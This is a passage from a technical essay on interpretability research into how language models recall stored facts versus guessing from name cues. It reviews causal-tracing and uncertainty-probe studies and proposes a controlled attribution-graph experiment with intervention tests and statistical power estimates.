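The distinction matters for older results. Meng and colleagues based their account of recall on 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, but Saynova and colleagues found possible cues in 510 of them and estimated that only about 478 could be exact recall.

Their own filters also miss some cues. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident completions about invented subjects for which the filters found no cues. Some of these linked the invented Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy, presumably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer.

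### What changed once the types were separate

Saynova and colleagues repeated causal tracing on each type. For exact recall, the most important states were in the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject, as Meng and colleagues had found. For guesswork and generic text, late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most. No single position was decisive for heuristic recall.

For a mix of exact recall, heuristic recall and guesswork in about equal numbers, the average again pointed to the middle layers at the subject, even though two-thirds of the prompts did not show that pattern on their own. Averaging unsorted attribution graphs could mislead in the same way.

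Saynova and colleagues also blocked attention from the end of the prompt to other positions, nine layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by about 50% for both guesswork and generic text, and had less effect for exact recall. For heuristic recall, blocking attention to the subject had almost no effect. This is odd when the cue is the sound of a name, and they say it needs more analysis.

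The types overlap on individual prompts. A small neural network given the causal-tracing results identified the type 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. Guesswork was the hardest type to identify. For GPT-2 XL, the network classified 138 of 250 guesses correctly and 51 as heuristic recall.

None of these experiments used attribution graphs, but their results suggest what to look for in one. More of the influence on the answer should come from the subject's position in the middle layers when the model recalls a fact, and from late layers at the end of the prompt when it guesses.

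However, part of the difference may come from probability. Saynova and colleagues found that states at the end of the prompt had larger effects for the least probable completions of each type than for the most probable ones. They suggest that their test of confidence may need improvement, or that models may work differently when probabilities are low. Exact recall completions were also generally more probable, so comparing them with guesswork changes both knowledge and probability.

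### Uncertainty and answers in the same layers

A model could also have a separate circuit for uncertainty, in which case graphs of known and unknown names might contain different components. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a separation in eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, using five datasets, mostly of factual recall questions.

The researchers sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's last-layer activations what share were correct. They used the probe's output as a measure of the model's confidence. They then disrupted parts of each model and checked whether the same disruptions changed both the answer and the probe's output.

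One experiment used causal tracing but erased the subject of a question instead of adding noise to it. If answers and uncertainty share components, a state that restores half of the correct answer's lost probability should also restore half of the probe's lost confidence. This rule usually explained more than 60% of the variation in the answer's probability. It did significantly better than chance in 403 of 414 combinations of model and question.

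The match was looser when Teplica and colleagues switched off whole attention or MLP layers one at a time. The median share of variation explained was 33%, but the match was still significantly better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. They conclude that the components for answering and for uncertainty were "largely, albeit not entirely, the same".

We therefore have little reason to expect an uncertain completion to have its own circuit in separate layers. Recall and guesswork are more likely to differ in which features are active within the same layers and how strongly those features contribute. The "known answer" and "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku could be consistent with this, since separate features can share a layer.

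The evidence has two weaknesses for this purpose. The probe reads the same last-layer activations that determine the answer, so damage to earlier layers will tend to affect both the probe's output and the answer. The causal-tracing experiment also excluded questions for which the correct answer had a probability of 5% or less. This apparently removed nearly half the sample, including confident wrong answers and probably many of the guesses.

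### Crossing knowledge with entropy

The Jordan and Batkin prompts differ in both knowledge and entropy, so a difference between their graphs could come from either.

A two-by-two design would vary the two factors separately. This proposed design combines published methods, but nobody appears to have carried it out with attribution graphs.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) has already separated knowledge from certainty in wrong answers. It asked three models each question six times and counted a fact as known if all six answers were correct and as unknown if none were. It then changed the prompts so that the models got some of the known facts wrong. The models gave 9% to 43% of these wrong answers with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. They also gave many correct answers with low certainty, so it should be possible to find all four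 combinations of knowledge and certainty.

All four cells should ask the same question, as in these examples:

| | Narrow spread | Wide spread |
|---|---|---|
| Fact stored | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" (Singapore) | "Elon Musk is a citizen of" (South Africa, Canada or the United States) |
| No stored fact | "Hirashima Hideyoshi is a citizen of" (Japan, from the name) | "Balo Windhair is a citizen of" (no obvious answer) |

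Three of the names come from PrISM's examples for GPT-2 XL. This comparison adds Musk because he has several citizenships, so a model could spread its probability among them even if it has stored the facts. "Stored" here means that the model has a link between the specific person and the answer. The model must also store the general link between Japanese names and Japan, but that link isn't a fact about Hideyoshi.

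The placements are provisional because PrISM measures how often an answer recurs across paraphrases, not entropy. A token can rank third on every list and still have a low probability. GPT-2 XL also repeatedly gave "Canada" for Windhair, apparently because of the wording, so that prompt may have a narrower spread than expected.

Some invented values for the effective number of features show what the extra cells contribute:

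| What affects the shape | Stored, narrow | Stored, wide | Not stored, narrow | Not stored, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only entropy | 20 | 35 | 20 | 35 |
| Only knowledge | 20 | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| Both | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 |

Comparing only the first and last cells, as with Jordan and Batkin, gives a difference of 15 in every row. With all four cells, researchers can calculate the effect of knowledge at each level of entropy and average the two:

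knowledge effect = ½ × [(not stored, narrow − stored, narrow) + (not stored, wide − stored, wide)]

This gives 0, 15 and 10 for the three rows. The corresponding effects of entropy are 15, 0 and 5.

The calculation only works if the two cells in each column have similar entropy. The entropy should also be calculated over answers, since Gemma's wide spread on the Dallas prompt came partly from different ways of continuing the sentence. One of the measures Simhi and colleagues use is semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning before calculating the spread.

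Even with matched entropy, well-known names differ from invented ones in familiarity. Researchers could control for this by choosing pairs of people about whom the model has stored different facts. Suppose it has stored one athlete's sport but not her birthplace, and another's birthplace but not her sport. Asking both questions about both athletes gives two prompts with a stored answer and two without. Each name and each question appears once in each group, so a difference between the groups can't come from the names or the questions alone.

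### Controls for the graphs

The remaining controls address the confounds described earlier:

| Control | Reason |
|---|---|
| Include obscure real names as well as invented ones, with the same number of tokens as the well-known names | Invented names can look unusual, and longer names add nodes |
| Use several paraphrases of each fact | A single wording may fail to elicit a fact that the model has stored |
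| Trace back from one output node in every graph | A wide spread otherwise adds output nodes |
| Prune each graph at several thresholds, such as 0.6 to 0.95 | The ranking of two graphs can reverse between thresholds |
| Report the share of influence that comes from error nodes | The transcoder may reconstruct unfamiliar names less well |
| Repeat the comparison with another type of transcoder | Path length depends on the type |

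Obscure names make the "no stored fact" label less certain. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes, about a similar label, that trying more variants of a prompt may produce a correct response to a question that seemed to have none. Six wrong answers could also come from recalling a false association. Invented names largely avoid both problems, so it makes sense to report the two groups separately. A difference that appeared only for invented names would suggest that the model was responding to unusual spelling.

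The labels also have to come from the model under study. Simhi and colleagues found that the facts two models could recall overlapped by about 82% on one set of trivia questions and 64% on another. Researchers working with Gemma 2 2B would therefore have to rebuild PrISM's lists, which cover GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models.

Paraphrases move words to new positions, so features are easier to compare than nodes. Friedman and Song released a tool for this but did not evaluate it. The tool adds up each feature's scores over all positions, combines the totals across paraphrases and drops features whose activation moves in opposite directions.

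The next test is whether the graph's shape contains information that isn't already in the output. Researchers could train one classifier to distinguish stored from missing facts using entropy, the top token's probability, the length of the name and the share of influence from error nodes, and a second using the same inputs plus the graph statistics. If the second isn't more accurate on new subjects and new questions, the shape adds nothing useful. The first classifier should be able to fit nonlinear relationships. Otherwise, the graph statistics may look informative only because they correct its poor use of entropy.

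The number of facts matters more than the number of prompts, because counting every paraphrase as a separate case would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the 5% significance level, a study needs about 16/d² independent facts in each group. This is 64 facts for a difference of 0.5 and 1,600 for a difference of 0.1. PrISM's 1,322 samples of exact recall for GPT-2 XL come from only 191 facts, enough to detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations.

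### Changing the features that differ

A difference that survives these controls is still a correlation, so the next step is to intervene in the original model. Researchers could suppress the differing features on prompts with a stored fact, and add them at the same activations to prompts without one. The model should recalculate its attention during these interventions, because familiarity may act through attention.

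It would be best to select both the features and the intervention strength on half of the pairs and test them on the other half. Reporting only the strength that worked best, as Friedman and Song did, tends to overstate the effects. Normal activations are a sensible starting point, since the unknown-entity feature that Che and Li tested in Gemma did little at normal strength.

For the random comparison, researchers could match each selected feature with a randomly drawn one that is active on the same prompt, in the same layer and at the same position, with a similar activation. The random sets should exclude all the selected features. In the forum post on Gemma 2 2B, the random sets had to reuse most of them. The probability that the selected set would have a larger effect than all of 99 random sets by chance is 1 in 100.

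Matching activation makes this a stricter test than matching only the number of features, because very active features can do more damage whatever they represent. For the same reason, Friedman and Song's extra comparison with a group of the most active features was useful.

The effect on the answer also has to be separated from general damage. Three measurements would help on the Jordan prompt: the logit of "basketball" relative to other sports, the total probability of all sports, and the change on unrelated prompts. The last can use the KL divergence between the model's original probabilities p and its new probabilities q:

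KL = Σ p ln(p / q)

KL divergence is zero when nothing changes, and Friedman and Song excluded interventions with a divergence above 1. On the tested prompt, where the answer is supposed to change, this limit could exclude a success. For example, lowering the probability of "basketball" from 72.8% to 5% gives a divergence of at least 1.6. The limit therefore makes more sense for unrelated prompts and for other facts about the same person.

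The experiments would be practical on a small model. Friedman and Song ran 154,345 interventions on Gemma 2 2B in 10.3 hours on one graphics processor, or about a quarter of a second each. At that rate, testing one selected set and 99 random sets on 400 prompts would take less than three hours.

### What the rival explanations predict

A difference between graphs of known and unknown names has at least four possible explanations. They predict different results:

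| Explanation | Shape of the graph | Suppressing the features | Transplanting the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model retrieves a stored association | Strong paths from the name to the answer when the fact is stored, at both levels of entropy | The answer falls relative to others of the same type | The source's answer becomes more likely for the unknown name |
| Generic cues are enough | Little difference at matched entropy, with paths from the question or the type of name | Cue features affect known and unknown names alike | An answer becomes more likely only if it fits the cue |
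| A gate detects familiarity | The difference follows the name, whether or not the fact is stored | The model declines more often or becomes less certain | The model answers more readily, but the source doesn't determine the answer |
| The difference is an artefact | It disappears or reverses with other settings or another transcoder | The effect is no larger than for matched random features | The effect is no larger than for matched random features |

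The cell with no stored fact and a narrow spread is the best one for distinguishing retrieval from the use of cues. If the model answers "Japan" for Hideyoshi because of how his name sounds, suppressing features shared by Japanese names should make "Japan" less likely for him and for similar invented names. Suppressing features for Thomas Ong should make "Singapore" less likely for Ong without changing the model's answers about other people's citizenships. If the model had answered the Ong prompt from a cue that PrISM missed, the suppression would also affect its answers for similar names.

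Retrieval and a familiarity gate are harder to tell apart, because under either one the model would process famous names differently from other names. The pairs of athletes help distinguish them. If a gate responds only to the name, it should be equally active whether or not the model knows the athlete's sport, so the graphs should not differ once the questions are balanced. If the model is retrieving the sport, the graphs should differ even though the names are the same.

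Another test is to transplant a tennis player's features as well as Jordan's. If both sets make a chat model name the same arbitrary sport for Batkin instead of declining, they are more likely to act as a gate than to carry information about the sport. The base model doesn't normally decline, so evidence of a gate there would have to come from another effect, such as more attention to the name.

To check for artefacts, researchers can also leave out the transcoder and copy the model's whole internal state from the last token of a known name to the last token of an unknown one, as Ferrando and colleagues did. If the state carries over the answer but the selected features don't, the information is probably in features they didn't select or in the part the transcoder failed to reconstruct. If neither has an effect, the fact may enter the computation at another position, so the experiment doesn't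 rule out retrieval.

More than one explanation can be true of the same model. Haiku may use a gate to decide whether to answer and a stored association to choose the sport. In that case, suppressing the gate's features on the Jordan prompt should produce more refusals, but "basketball" should remain the most likely sport when Haiku answers. If the features for his sport are suppressed instead, Haiku should still answer but name a different sport.
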